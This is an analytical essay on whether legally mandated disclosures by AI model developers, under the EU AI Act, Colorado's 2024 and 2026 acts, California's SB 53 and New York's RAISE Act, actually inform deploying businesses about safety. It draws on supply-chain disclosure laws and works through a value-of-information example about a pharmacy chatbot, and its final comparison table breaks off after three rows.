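# Does mandated disclosure by AI developers inform the companies that deploy their models about safety?

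## How disclosure is meant to work, and when it informs a decision

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires a company to state facts about its products or conduct and leaves it to readers to act on them. Calorie counts on menus, interest rates on loan offers and the filings of listed companies are familiar examples. Since 2010 several governments have used it to address forced labour and armed conflict in supply chains. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now also require companies that train large AI models to give information to the businesses that build on them. They assume that a business that knows more about a model will make safer choices with it. The AI rules are too new to have produced much evidence on that point, but the supply-chain laws have been in force long enough to produce a good deal.

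One test case is a pharmacy chain planning a website assistant to answer customers' questions about opening hours, stock, doses and whether they can take two medicines together. The chain buys access to a foundation model, a large AI model that companies can adapt to many tasks (EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model). The developer is the company that trains such a model and releases it or sells access to it. If the chain's own programmers connect the model to its stock list and medicines database and open the result to customers, EU law treats the chain as a downstream provider, a company that builds a foundation model into an AI system which it supplies to others or puts into service. If the chain buys a finished assistant from a software firm, that firm is the downstream provider and the chain is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. In general discussion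 "deployer" covers both roles, and the distinction matters only where the law gives them different duties or information.

Before launch, the chain wants to know how often the model misstates a child's dose, whether it catches dangerous combinations of drugs, and whether a persistent customer can persuade it to ignore its instructions. Developers usually report this kind of information in a model card, a document released with a model that describes its intended uses, test results and limits. For leading models, they publish longer versions called system cards. A card can give many accurate figures on programming and mathematics but contain nothing about doses.

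### What the supply-chain laws require

In the strict sense, a disclosure law makes a company state facts without requiring it to change what it does. Most of the evidence comes from four such laws.

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform of 2010, covers four conflict minerals (tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold) whose trade has financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). A listed company first determines whether it makes, or pays others to make, products that need any of the four minerals. If so, it tries to find out which country the minerals came from. If it then has reason to believe that they may have come from the DRC or its neighbours, and not from scrap, it must trace their source and chain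 of custody and report on the effort. The reports go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, which publishes them. Congress wanted to cut the armed groups' income, and one sponsor hoped that consumers and investors would make better-informed decisions. The rule allows a company to buy minerals whose sale funded a militia, as long as it reports what it found.

The rule once required companies to identify products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 a federal appeals court held that forcing companies to say this about their own goods violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ruling removed the plainest statement from the disclosures and left a description of the companies' inquiries. In 2017 the SEC's staff went further, announcing that it would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the due-diligence part,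 although GAO points out that the staff's position does not bind the commission. According to a law firm's notice on Mondaq, the same arrangement was still in place for the June 2026 filings. It may not last, since a repeal bill, H.R. 7085 (2026), came out of committee in March 2026, and in June the chairman and vice-chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end the requirements, or at least to revise or waive them.

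California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, also passed in 2010, covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and take in more than $100 million a year worldwide. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, each must post on its website to what extent, "if any", it does five things about slavery and trafficking: verify its supply chain, audit suppliers, require direct suppliers to certify their materials, hold staff and contractors to account, and train managers. A company that does none of these must say so under each heading. The only remedy is a court order sought by the Attorney General. *Mandated Social Disclosure*, a study of how retailers responded to the act, explains that the legislature believed consumers cannot tell which companies make an effort without disclosure. It also notes that the act does not require companies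 to change their practices.

Britain followed with section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015*. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, it applies to businesses with a worldwide turnover of £36 million or more. Each must publish a modern slavery statement every year, describing what it does about forced labour in its operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it. The act lists six topics that the statement "may" cover, including risks, due diligence and training, but none is compulsory. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps, and the act's official notes confirm that section 54 requires no action beyond the statement.

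Australia's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* requires organisations with annual revenue of at least A$100 million to describe their supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what they do about those risks and how they judge whether it works. The statements go on a free public register. If an organisation fails to comply, the minister can ask for an explanation or a correction, and can publish the organisation's name if it provides neither within the time allowed, which is at least 28 days.

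A due-diligence law goes beyond disclosure by requiring a company to look for harms in its supply chain and act on what it finds. An early example is France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law, which makes large companies draw up and carry out a plan against human-rights abuses. Australia may be moving the same way. In *Strengthening Australia's legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a new crime of failing to prevent modern slavery. Prosecutors would have to prove that the slavery occurred and was connected to the company's sourcing, and the company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *New criminal offence for failure to prevent modern slavery on the way*, calls the crime "a substantive due diligence-style obligation". As of August 2026, the proposed offence had yet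 to receive final government approval. The government also plans civil penalties for breaches of the reporting duty.

### The steps between a fact and a safer choice

However different their subjects, these laws and the new AI laws depend on the same sequence of events:

1. The discloser knows the fact.
2. The discloser states it.
3. The reader gets the statement and understands it.
4. The reader has an alternative and a reason to take it.
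5. The discloser sees how readers choose, and responds.

If any of the first four steps fails, the reader's decision doesn't change. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, a disclosed fact would affect a decision about 41% of the time. The last step, in which the developer improves its next model because customers rejected this one, serves a broader goal. A single deployer can make a safer choice without it.

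Maria Maciá, a law professor who analysed three years of conflict-minerals filings, writes in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (2023) that for disclosure to work, readers must read it, process it rationally, and care about its content in the way the regulator expects. One of her two examples from finance is the US Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders state their rates and fees, but economists found no measurable fall in interest rates. Her other example is disclosure under securities law, which does seem to have pushed managers to look after shareholders. One plausible reason for the difference is that professional investors read filings for a living and can sell their shares quickly, while a household that needs a loan this week can do neither.

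A reader can also care about a disclosed fact without knowing what to do about it. Maciá observes that a shopper who reads a conflict-minerals report carefully may still not know whether to punish a company that buys in the DRC with imperfect checks or one that has left the region and its miners behind. The pharmacy chain could face a similar problem if one model makes fewer dosing errors and another is harder to manipulate. It could not decide which to buy from the model cards alone, even if both were accurate.

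Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule in ways the lawmaker did not want. Maciá cites a US rule that made companies disclose any waiver of their ethics codes. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne predicted that companies would loosen their codes to need fewer waivers, and a later study found that more than a fifth of its sample had done something similar. An AI developer that must report on known uses can similarly forbid medical use in its terms of service and not test the model on doses.

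### Who informs whom

The comparison between supply chains and AI is limited mainly by a difference in who reports to whom. Supply-chain laws require the buyer to report on its suppliers to consumers and investors, while AI laws require the supplier to report on its own product to the business that buys it. A phone maker that files under section 1502 has to describe, for shoppers, smelters and mines it has never dealt with, whereas an AI developer describes a model on its own computers for a customer about to sign a contract.

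That should make some steps easier. A developer can test its own model directly, whereas the phone maker must ask a supplier, who must ask another supplier. The developer still doesn't know everything, because the pharmacy's assistant combines the model with the chain's database, instructions and customers, and only the chain can test that combination. Delivery is also simpler, because the readers are businesses with a contact at the developer, and many have engineers or lawyers who can read a technical document. Most importantly, these businesses have a selfish reason to pay attention. The pharmacy chain, for example, wants to avoid lawsuits over a wrong dose. Maciá notes that disclosures often fail to interest people even when the facts affect them, and that a scheme that relies on altruism may have a harder time still.

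Other steps stay as hard as they were, and stating the fact may be harder. The phone maker reports mostly on the conduct of others, while the developer has to describe the faults of its own product to a buyer it wants to win, in a document that competitors and claimants' lawyers may also obtain. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to use stock wording so general that a careful company and a careless one could both publish it. Alternatives are still hard to find, since few developers sell the most capable models and a chain that has built its assistant around one of them must pay to switch. The chain's motive also extends only to its own losses. Where a bad answer hurts a customer who never traces the harm to the assistant, the scheme again relies on conscience, much as the slavery laws do.

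A developer can respond by repairing its model directly, while a phone maker has to persuade a smelter on another continent to change. But one pharmacy chain is a small account, and a developer may not notice why the chain left.

Evidence from supply chains is therefore more useful for predicting how AI developers will write disclosures than how their customers will use them. Even if shoppers ignored modern slavery statements, a procurement officer at a pharmacy chain might still read a safety disclosure, but if companies with something to hide wrote vaguely when the law let them, AI developers might well do the same.

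### What a disclosure is worth to its reader

In the sense that matters for safety, a disclosure informs a deployer when its value of information is above zero. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be for having seen a piece of information before deciding. It equals the expected result of choosing the best action after each possible message, minus the expected result of the best action without any message. It can be above zero only if at least one thing the disclosure might contain would change what the deployer does, so a document can be true, complete and widely read without informing any deployer.

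Give the pharmacy chain some invented numbers. Launching the assistant gains 100 if the model is safe for this use and loses 300 if it is not. Staying with the telephone line gains and loses nothing. Experience with similar products puts the chance of an unsafe model at 20%. If the chain launches blind, it can expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20,

which beats zero, so it launches.

Now the developer discloses the result of a test on medicines questions. The test flags 90% of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. The chain will see no flag if the model is safe and passes (0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases) or unsafe and slips through (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%). If it launches only then, it can expect

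0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 300 = 66.

When the test flags the model, the odds are 18 to 8 that it is unsafe, and the chain sensibly stays with the telephone. Having the test result raises the expected value from 20 to 66, so the result is worth 46. Knowing for certain whether the model is safe would be worth 60.

Suppose instead that the test flags 50% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones. A flag is still evidence, because it raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 24%. But with these stakes, launching is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 25%, so the chain launches whether or not the model is flagged. Its expected value stays at 20, and the test result is worth nothing. Starting from a 20% risk, a flag changes the decision only if the test flags unsafe models more than four-thirds as often as safe ones. The ratio is five to four for this test, compared with nine to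 one for the useful test.

Stock wording such as "Users should evaluate the model for their specific application" is as likely to appear on a safe model's card as on an unsafe one's, so its likelihood ratio is one to one. A deployer who put the risk at 20% before reading the sentence should still put it at 20% afterward, so getting more people to read it would not make it useful.

The average value of a test result is proportional to the share of deployers who read it. If only a quarter read the 90-and-10 result and the rest launch without reading it, its average value falls to 46 ÷ 4 = 11.5. At that level of reading, a perfect test would average only 15, a gain of 3.5, while persuading a second quarter of deployers to read the existing test would add 11.5. A regulator who works only on the accuracy of documentation may therefore achieve less than one who gets more deployers to read it.

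Two changes to the example show how much depends on the deployer's position and how little on the document.

The first is to give the chain an option between launching and cancelling, such as an assistant that passes every medicines question to a pharmacist. If this option gains 30 with a safe model and loses 30 with an unsafe one, its expected value without the test is 18, slightly less than the 20 from a full launch. It becomes the better choice when the weak test raises a flag, so using the test increases the chain's expected value from 20 to 24.6. The test is therefore worth 4.6 to a chain with this option, but nothing to one that can only launch or cancel.

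The other change is in who bears the harm. If customers bear nine-tenths of it, an unsafe launch costs the chain 30 instead of 300. Even when the good test flags the model, launching brings the chain an expected 0.08 × 100 − 0.18 × 30 = 2.6 over all cases, so it launches anyway. The test is as accurate as before and the danger to customers is the same, but the disclosure now has no value to the chain, the only party that can act on it. Liability rules and duties of care may therefore determine whether AI documentation has any effect, regardless of its content.

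### Why good developers might disclose without a law

Information this valuable to buyers may not need to be mandated. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers disclose voluntarily because buyers take silence as a bad sign.

Suppose five developers have models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to the pharmacy chain, and each knows its own figure and can prove it. If none of them discloses, the chain will pay the average, 60, for any model. The developers at 100 and 80 would be underpaid, so they publish. The average among the rest falls to 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. The average then falls to 30, and the developer at 40 publishes. Only the developer at 20 is still silent, so the chain can infer its figure. The chain has then learned all five figures without a law requiring disclosure.

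The argument depends on several conditions. The seller must know the fact, and the buyer must know that the seller knows. The seller must be able to prove it, or face punishment for lying. Publishing must cost little. The buyer must notice what is missing and assume the worst. The lawyers Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel applied the argument to corporate finance in 1984. In Maciá's account, their version requires that the information concern the company and not its whole industry, a condition that matters for supply chains.

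She finds several of these conditions missing in supply chains. Competitors often buy from the same suppliers, so one company's research into a smelter also reveals something about its rivals, and each has a reason to let another pay for it. Managers may also prefer not to investigate, because a bad finding would embarrass them personally and shareholders cannot easily check the excuse that tracing is impossible. A lack of voluntary disclosure is therefore weak evidence that buyers do not care, and a legal duty to disclose can reveal facts that buyers would have paid for.

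For AI models, the weak point is probably that the buyer doesn't know what the seller knows. A developer that publishes nothing about children's doses may be withholding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. If the chain believes that most silent developers never ran it, the chain will treat silence as roughly average news, and a developer with a bad result can conceal it by saying nothing. A law that made every developer state whether it had tested for a named use would prevent this, as California's act does for its five headings. A law that lets developers use stock wording could do harm, because every card would then have an entry on the subject and a buyer could no longer learn anything from a missing entry.

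### The case against mandated disclosure, and the reply

The broadest criticism of mandated disclosure comes from the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in their 2010 article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* and their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that it demands too much of everyone. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them well, and readers have to find, understand and use them, and it is rare for all three to succeed. Readers have the most trouble. Many cannot follow the documents, and many would rather not make the decision at all. The documents are too long, and over a lifetime people receive too many consent forms, privacy policies and loan papers. Lawmakers keep mandating disclosure anyway, they say, because it costs the treasury little and offends few people, and when one disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to order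 a longer one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that people facing an unfamiliar choice mostly want advice from someone who knows, and that data is a poor substitute.

Much of this concerns patients, borrowers and shoppers, whereas a pharmacy chain can hire people to read disclosures. But the number of disclosures can still be a problem for businesses, since the chain buys from many software suppliers and the AI model is one item in a long review. Advice such as "do not use this model for paediatric doses without a pharmacist" may also help the chain more than forty pages of scores.

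In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil accept that many disclosure schemes fail, and ask what distinguishes the ones that work. Their answer is targeted transparency, in which a law requires companies to publish specific facts, in a standard form, to a known group of people, for a stated purpose. Such a scheme works when readers get the facts as part of something they already do, at the moment of choice and without extra effort, and when the companies can see the resulting choices and have reason to respond.

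The most famous example of disclosure is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants have had to post at the door since 1998. Diners see the grade while it is still easy to go elsewhere. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after the grades were introduced, and for years this was the standard success story of disclosure. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the question in 2019 with better data and could not confirm the result. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness later fell in neighbouring counties that had made no changes. This considerably weakens the evidence that the grades reduced illness, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about why people use a grade on the door more than an inspection report in a county office.

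The pharmacy chain makes its choice at a procurement review, much as a diner does at the restaurant door. The review takes place before the chain signs a contract, and it involves a checklist and a person who can refuse. A test result on medicines questions has a fair chance of changing the choice if it arrives in time for the review and lets the reviewer compare two models. If the same result is on page 140 of a system card that an engineer opens after the chain has signed, it will not affect the launch.

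## What the law makes AI developers tell the companies that use their models

In the European Union, companies have a right to information about a model before they sign a contract. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to draw up documentation, keep it current and make it available to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their AI systems. This covers, for example, a pharmacy chain that is still comparing two models. The documents can therefore arrive in time for a procurement review, though their required contents suit that review less well than their timing does.

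The duty has two parts, which the law firm Steptoe (2024) sets out in a summary of the act. The documentation must give the recipient a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable it to meet its own obligations under the act. It must also contain at least the elements listed in Annex XII. The first part is an open standard, whereas for the second a developer's lawyers can check the documentation against the list.

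### The eleven items of Annex XII

The table goes through the checklist, as the European Commission's *Annex XII* page gives it, and sorts each item by its main use.

| Item | Mainly helps with | What the pharmacy chain could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Safety | Whether the developer means the model for medicines questions |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Safety | Whether the developer forbids medical use |
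| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | Integration | How old the model is and how to get it |
| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware or software | Integration | Whether the model can query the medicines database |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Integration | What to install |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Integration | Roughly what hardware the model needs, if the chain runs it itself |
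| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Integration | Whether the model accepts a photograph of a prescription |
| 1(h) Licence | Integration | On what terms the chain may use the model |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration | Integration | Which tools and instructions the programmers need |
| 2(b) Formats again, with maximum sizes | Integration | How much of a patient leaflet fits into one query |
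| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation | Safety, indirectly | What type of data the developer used and where it came from |

Eight items in Annex XII help a programmer connect the model, and three bear on safety. This sorting is arguable, since a release date, for instance, also indicates how out of date the model's knowledge of medicines may be. But however the items are sorted, none of them requires test results. The word "testing" appears only in item 2(c), which covers the type and provenance of the test data and how the developer curated it. A developer can therefore complete the checklist by describing the test data without reporting how the model performed.

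The other two safety items describe how the developer wants customers to use the model. They matter legally, since a chain that ignores a ban on medical use breaches its contract. But like stock wording, they contain little information about how often the model gets a child's dose wrong.

### Where the test results go

Article 53(1)(a) of the act requires developers to keep a technical file for regulators that includes the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation". Developers must provide the file on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the file's minimum contents. The annex's first section, which applies to every general-purpose model, overlaps heavily with Annex XII and adds design choices, computing power, energy use and the developer's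 methods for detecting bias in its data.

The second section applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For these models the file must describe the evaluation strategies in detail, "including evaluation results", along with the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. If the developer has attacked the model itself or paid others to do so, the file must describe that too. This covers much of what the pharmacy chain wanted to know about persistent customers, but the annex does not send the file to companies that deploy the model.

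This arrangement has some justification. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a general score might mislead a pharmacist as easily as inform one, and the pharmacy chain would have to test its finished assistant anyway. Detailed accounts of successful attacks would also help attackers. But some facts about a model hold across products, such as how easily users can pressure it into ignoring its instructions. A developer can measure these once, on a scale few customers could afford, and share the results without publishing the attack methods.

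Annex XII does not list test results, so downstream providers can claim them only under the open standard. They can argue that nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how it performed, and that Annex XII sets out only the minimum a developer must supply. A developer can answer that lawmakers named evaluation results when they wanted them, in Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, and left them out of the downstream list. The downstream providers probably have the better reading, since the standard would add nothing if the checklist always satisfied it. Even so, a developer might be able to satisfy the standard without giving figures, by supplying a page of prose about limitations that could easily be stock wording.

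### The Model Documentation Form and the 14-day request

Developers can also sign a voluntary EU code to help demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories commit to recording all the information listed in the Model Documentation Form, a template that combines the items of Annex XII with those of the first section of Annex XI. A separate chapter on safety and security covers evaluation results for systemic-risk models, and signatories send the reports it requires to the AI Office. They publish summaries of those reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

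Each entry in the form is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Downstream providers receive the intended uses, acceptable use policies, licences, formats, means of integration and basic information on the training data. Only the authorities receive figures on computing power and energy, and the reasons for design choices. Developers should make the downstream entries available without waiting for a request, whereas authorities must request theirs through the AI Office.

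The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing those entries but does not require it. It does require a public contact point where downstream providers can ask for the documentation "or other necessary information". This other information could matter more to the pharmacy chain than the form itself. Signatories must supply it if a downstream provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to the provider's own system, or to comply with the act. They must do so within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request unless circumstances are exceptional.

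So the chain could ask the developer how often the model misstates a child's dose. If the developer has the figure, it would have to supply it or explain why the chain doesn't need it or why it is a trade secret. If the developer has never run the test, the chapter doesn't require it to, but the chain would at least learn that the developer isn't withholding a bad result. The arrangement works best for a customer that already knows what to ask. A smaller pharmacy that has never heard of attacks on a model's instructions would receive only the form.

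Some developers are also exempt from parts of these rules. The 14-day limit binds only developers that signed the code. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, though both still had to comply with Article 53 by other means. Developers of free and open-source models that meet the act's conditions owe downstream providers no Article 53 documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A company that modifies a model enough to become the provider of a new one takes on the documentation duties itself, but the code limits them to the modification.

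### The company that buys a finished assistant

All of this assumes that the chain builds its own assistant. If it buys one from a software firm, Article 53(1)(b) entitles the firm, not the chain, to the model developer's documentation. Article 89 also gives the right to complain to the AI Office to downstream providers, which here means the software firm. The chain has to rely on the "instructions for use", which the act defines as the provider's information on, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use.

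Article 13 sets out what these instructions must contain, and it is far more specific about safety than Annex XII. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy, with the metrics used, and the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider's tests have established. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health or safety, explain how people should oversee the system and, where appropriate, report its performance for particular groups, which for a pharmacy might include children. The software firm would have to give its customer accuracy figures, although Annex XII does not entitle it to any from its own supplier.

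But Article 13 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products that an outside body must assess. An assistant that checks whether a particular patient can combine two medicines may count as a medical device and fall into the product group. One that reports opening hours and reads out package leaflets probably does not, in which case the chain gets only the information it can negotiate. Article 25(4) also requires providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the providers need.

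The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act, shows the changes made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The rules for listed purposes, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including Article 13, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must adopt those limits by August 2027. If the pharmacy's assistant is a medical device, the chain may therefore have to rely on the instructions that medical-device law requires.

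Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches only since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a fine for poor downstream documentation. Four months is a short time to investigate a developer and hear its defence, so we can infer little from this about how strict the Commission will be.

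### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado addressed the relationship between developers and deployers more directly than any other American state discussed here. Its first attempt, Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024 and covered "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. That duty concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups.

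The 2024 act required developers to give deployers documents describing how they had evaluated the system for performance and discrimination before selling it, what they had done to reduce the risks of discrimination, how they had checked their data, and what limitations were known "or reasonably foreseeable". Where feasible, developers also had to supply what deployers needed for their own impact assessments, and the act named model cards as one way to do this. A developer that discovered its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, had to warn the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days.

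A passage that reappears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) let the attorney general evaluate this documentation for compliance and exempted it from the state's open-records law. A developer could therefore be frank with the state without revealing its weaknesses to competitors.

The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The privacy lawyer Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes it as "never implemented" in *A view from DC*. There is therefore no evidence of what deployers would have done with the documents.

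### What remains in the 2026 act

The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it shifts the focus from governance and algorithmic discrimination to disclosure and documentation.

The new act covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the developer must give each deployer:

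- a general statement of intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the technology;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

Under the new text, developers no longer have to describe their evaluation, safeguards or data checks, and they have to report only known limitations. A developer that never tested its hiring tool on older applicants has no known limitation to report on that point, though the 2024 wording might have required it to mention a foreseeable one. The new text also drops the 90-day warning to deployers and the attorney general. It is wider in one respect, because "known risks" can be of any kind, while most of the old list concerned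 discrimination.

Colorado did gain a clearer rule about changes. A developer must notify each deployer of a "material update" within a reasonable time. This covers any patch, release or new version, including changes to model parameters, default settings or documentation, if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to affect performance materially in a way relevant to the intended use. Cosmetic changes and routine bug fixes don't count. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they have been published. The EU's code doesn't require direct notice. Signatories must revise their documentation after relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years, but a customer that doesn't check the documentation again may not learn of a change. Even in Colorado, the notice can arrive after the update, since the act does not give deployers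 time to test a new version before it reaches their users.

The act also gives developers and deployers a financial reason to care about the documents. In a discrimination case, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A deployer that uses a tool outside those limits bears the risk itself, so it has good reason to read the statement of intended uses. The developer can limit its own liability by writing that statement narrowly, so it may draft this part more carefully than the rest of the document.

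### How a foundation model can fall outside the act

Most foundation models are sold for general use, so several of the Colorado act's exclusions can apply to them. A chatbot that answers questions is not covered technology if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to be excluded this way. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), points to a similar exclusion for component makers who have no actual knowledge that someone else is building their component into a covered system.

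The Colorado act would not entitle the pharmacy chain to any documents about its assistant, because the assistant answers parents' questions about doses and does not decide anyone's eligibility for anything. The act also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and most pharmacies are covered. That exemption does not extend to employment. If the chain bought a product for ranking job applicants that was built on the same foundation model, the product's developer would have to give it the full set of documents.

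Draft rules from the attorney general would require some companies to pass documentation down the supply chain. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in the version proposed on 11 August, define a "midstream developer" as a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product. It would have to obtain the upstream developer's documentation and make it available to its customers. The draft gives the example of a company that builds an application on third-party "foundational LLMs" (large language models) and sells it to businesses. This would close the gap that EU law leaves between the downstream provider and the deployer, but only if the upstream documentation exists. A foundation-model developer that has stayed outside the act has no duty to write any, and the draft's example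 requires the application company to obtain documents only "to the extent possible".

The August draft sets a stricter standard for the quality of disclosure than the act does. Developers must give deployers "a meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of known limitations and risks. They may withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, must cite the legal authority for doing so, and must still convey enough to satisfy the act without revealing a secret. The draft does not require developers to run any test or report any figure. The office apparently had not settled the matter when it published the draft, since the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) lists detailed requirements on known limitations among the topics on which the office sought comment.

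These rules are not final. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office must adopt its rules on consumer notices and rights before 1 January 2027, but may choose whether to adopt the rest, including those on developer documentation. It issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, where business groups objected to the short time for compliance, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, made the same objection for the US Chamber of Commerce and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that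 this promise is not binding.

When a deployer turns somebody down, it must tell that person which data it used, and the interim draft presumes that the deployer knows which sources its vendors rely on. This provision could do more for documentation than the rules on developers, because it would give every deployer a strong reason to demand the information from its vendors before signing. Crenshaw also opposed this provision and considers it unworkable for companies with many suppliers.

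Only the attorney general can enforce the act's documentation duties. A breach is a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, before acting on a breach it thinks can be fixed, the office must give the developer 60 days to fix it, unless the breach was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. One person working two days a week can answer complaints, but is unlikely to read many developers' documents to check whether their lists of limitations are complete.

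### Laws written for the public and the state

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, often discussed alongside these laws, address catastrophic risks from the largest models. The disclosures they require are not intended for deployers.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a transparency report listing the model's intended uses, languages, types of output and general restrictions on use. The report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer can put all this in a system card. It must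 also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

California therefore puts assessment results where a deployer can read them, which Annex XII does not. But the assessments cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that misstates children's doses could harm many people one at a time and still fall well outside that definition. The pharmacy chain would learn a good deal about a danger it can do little about, but nothing the act requires would help it decide whether to launch.

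New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The act does not require them to tell businesses running the same model about an incident.

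The federal AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Congress has not enacted, comes closest to addressing the pharmacy's question. The version introduced in December 2023, H.R. 6881, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers of widely used foundation models must tell the public and the commission. Possible disclosures include a model's intended purposes, known limitations and performance in evaluations, and the precautions its developer takes where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, such as on medical questions. Deployers would get the same information as the public, with no right to ask for more.

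The table sets these laws side by side. "Systemic-risk models" are those covered by the second section of Annex XI.

| Law | Who discloses | Who reads | Safety content | What triggers an update | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Model developer | Downstream provider | Intended tasks, use policy, data; an open duty to explain limitations; no listed test results | Duty to keep documents current; no direct notice of changes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
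| EU, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Model developer | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Evaluation results; adversarial testing for systemic-risk models | Duty to keep the file current | As above |
| EU, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight | No separate trigger; must cover changes planned in advance | As above, with lower caps for smaller firms |
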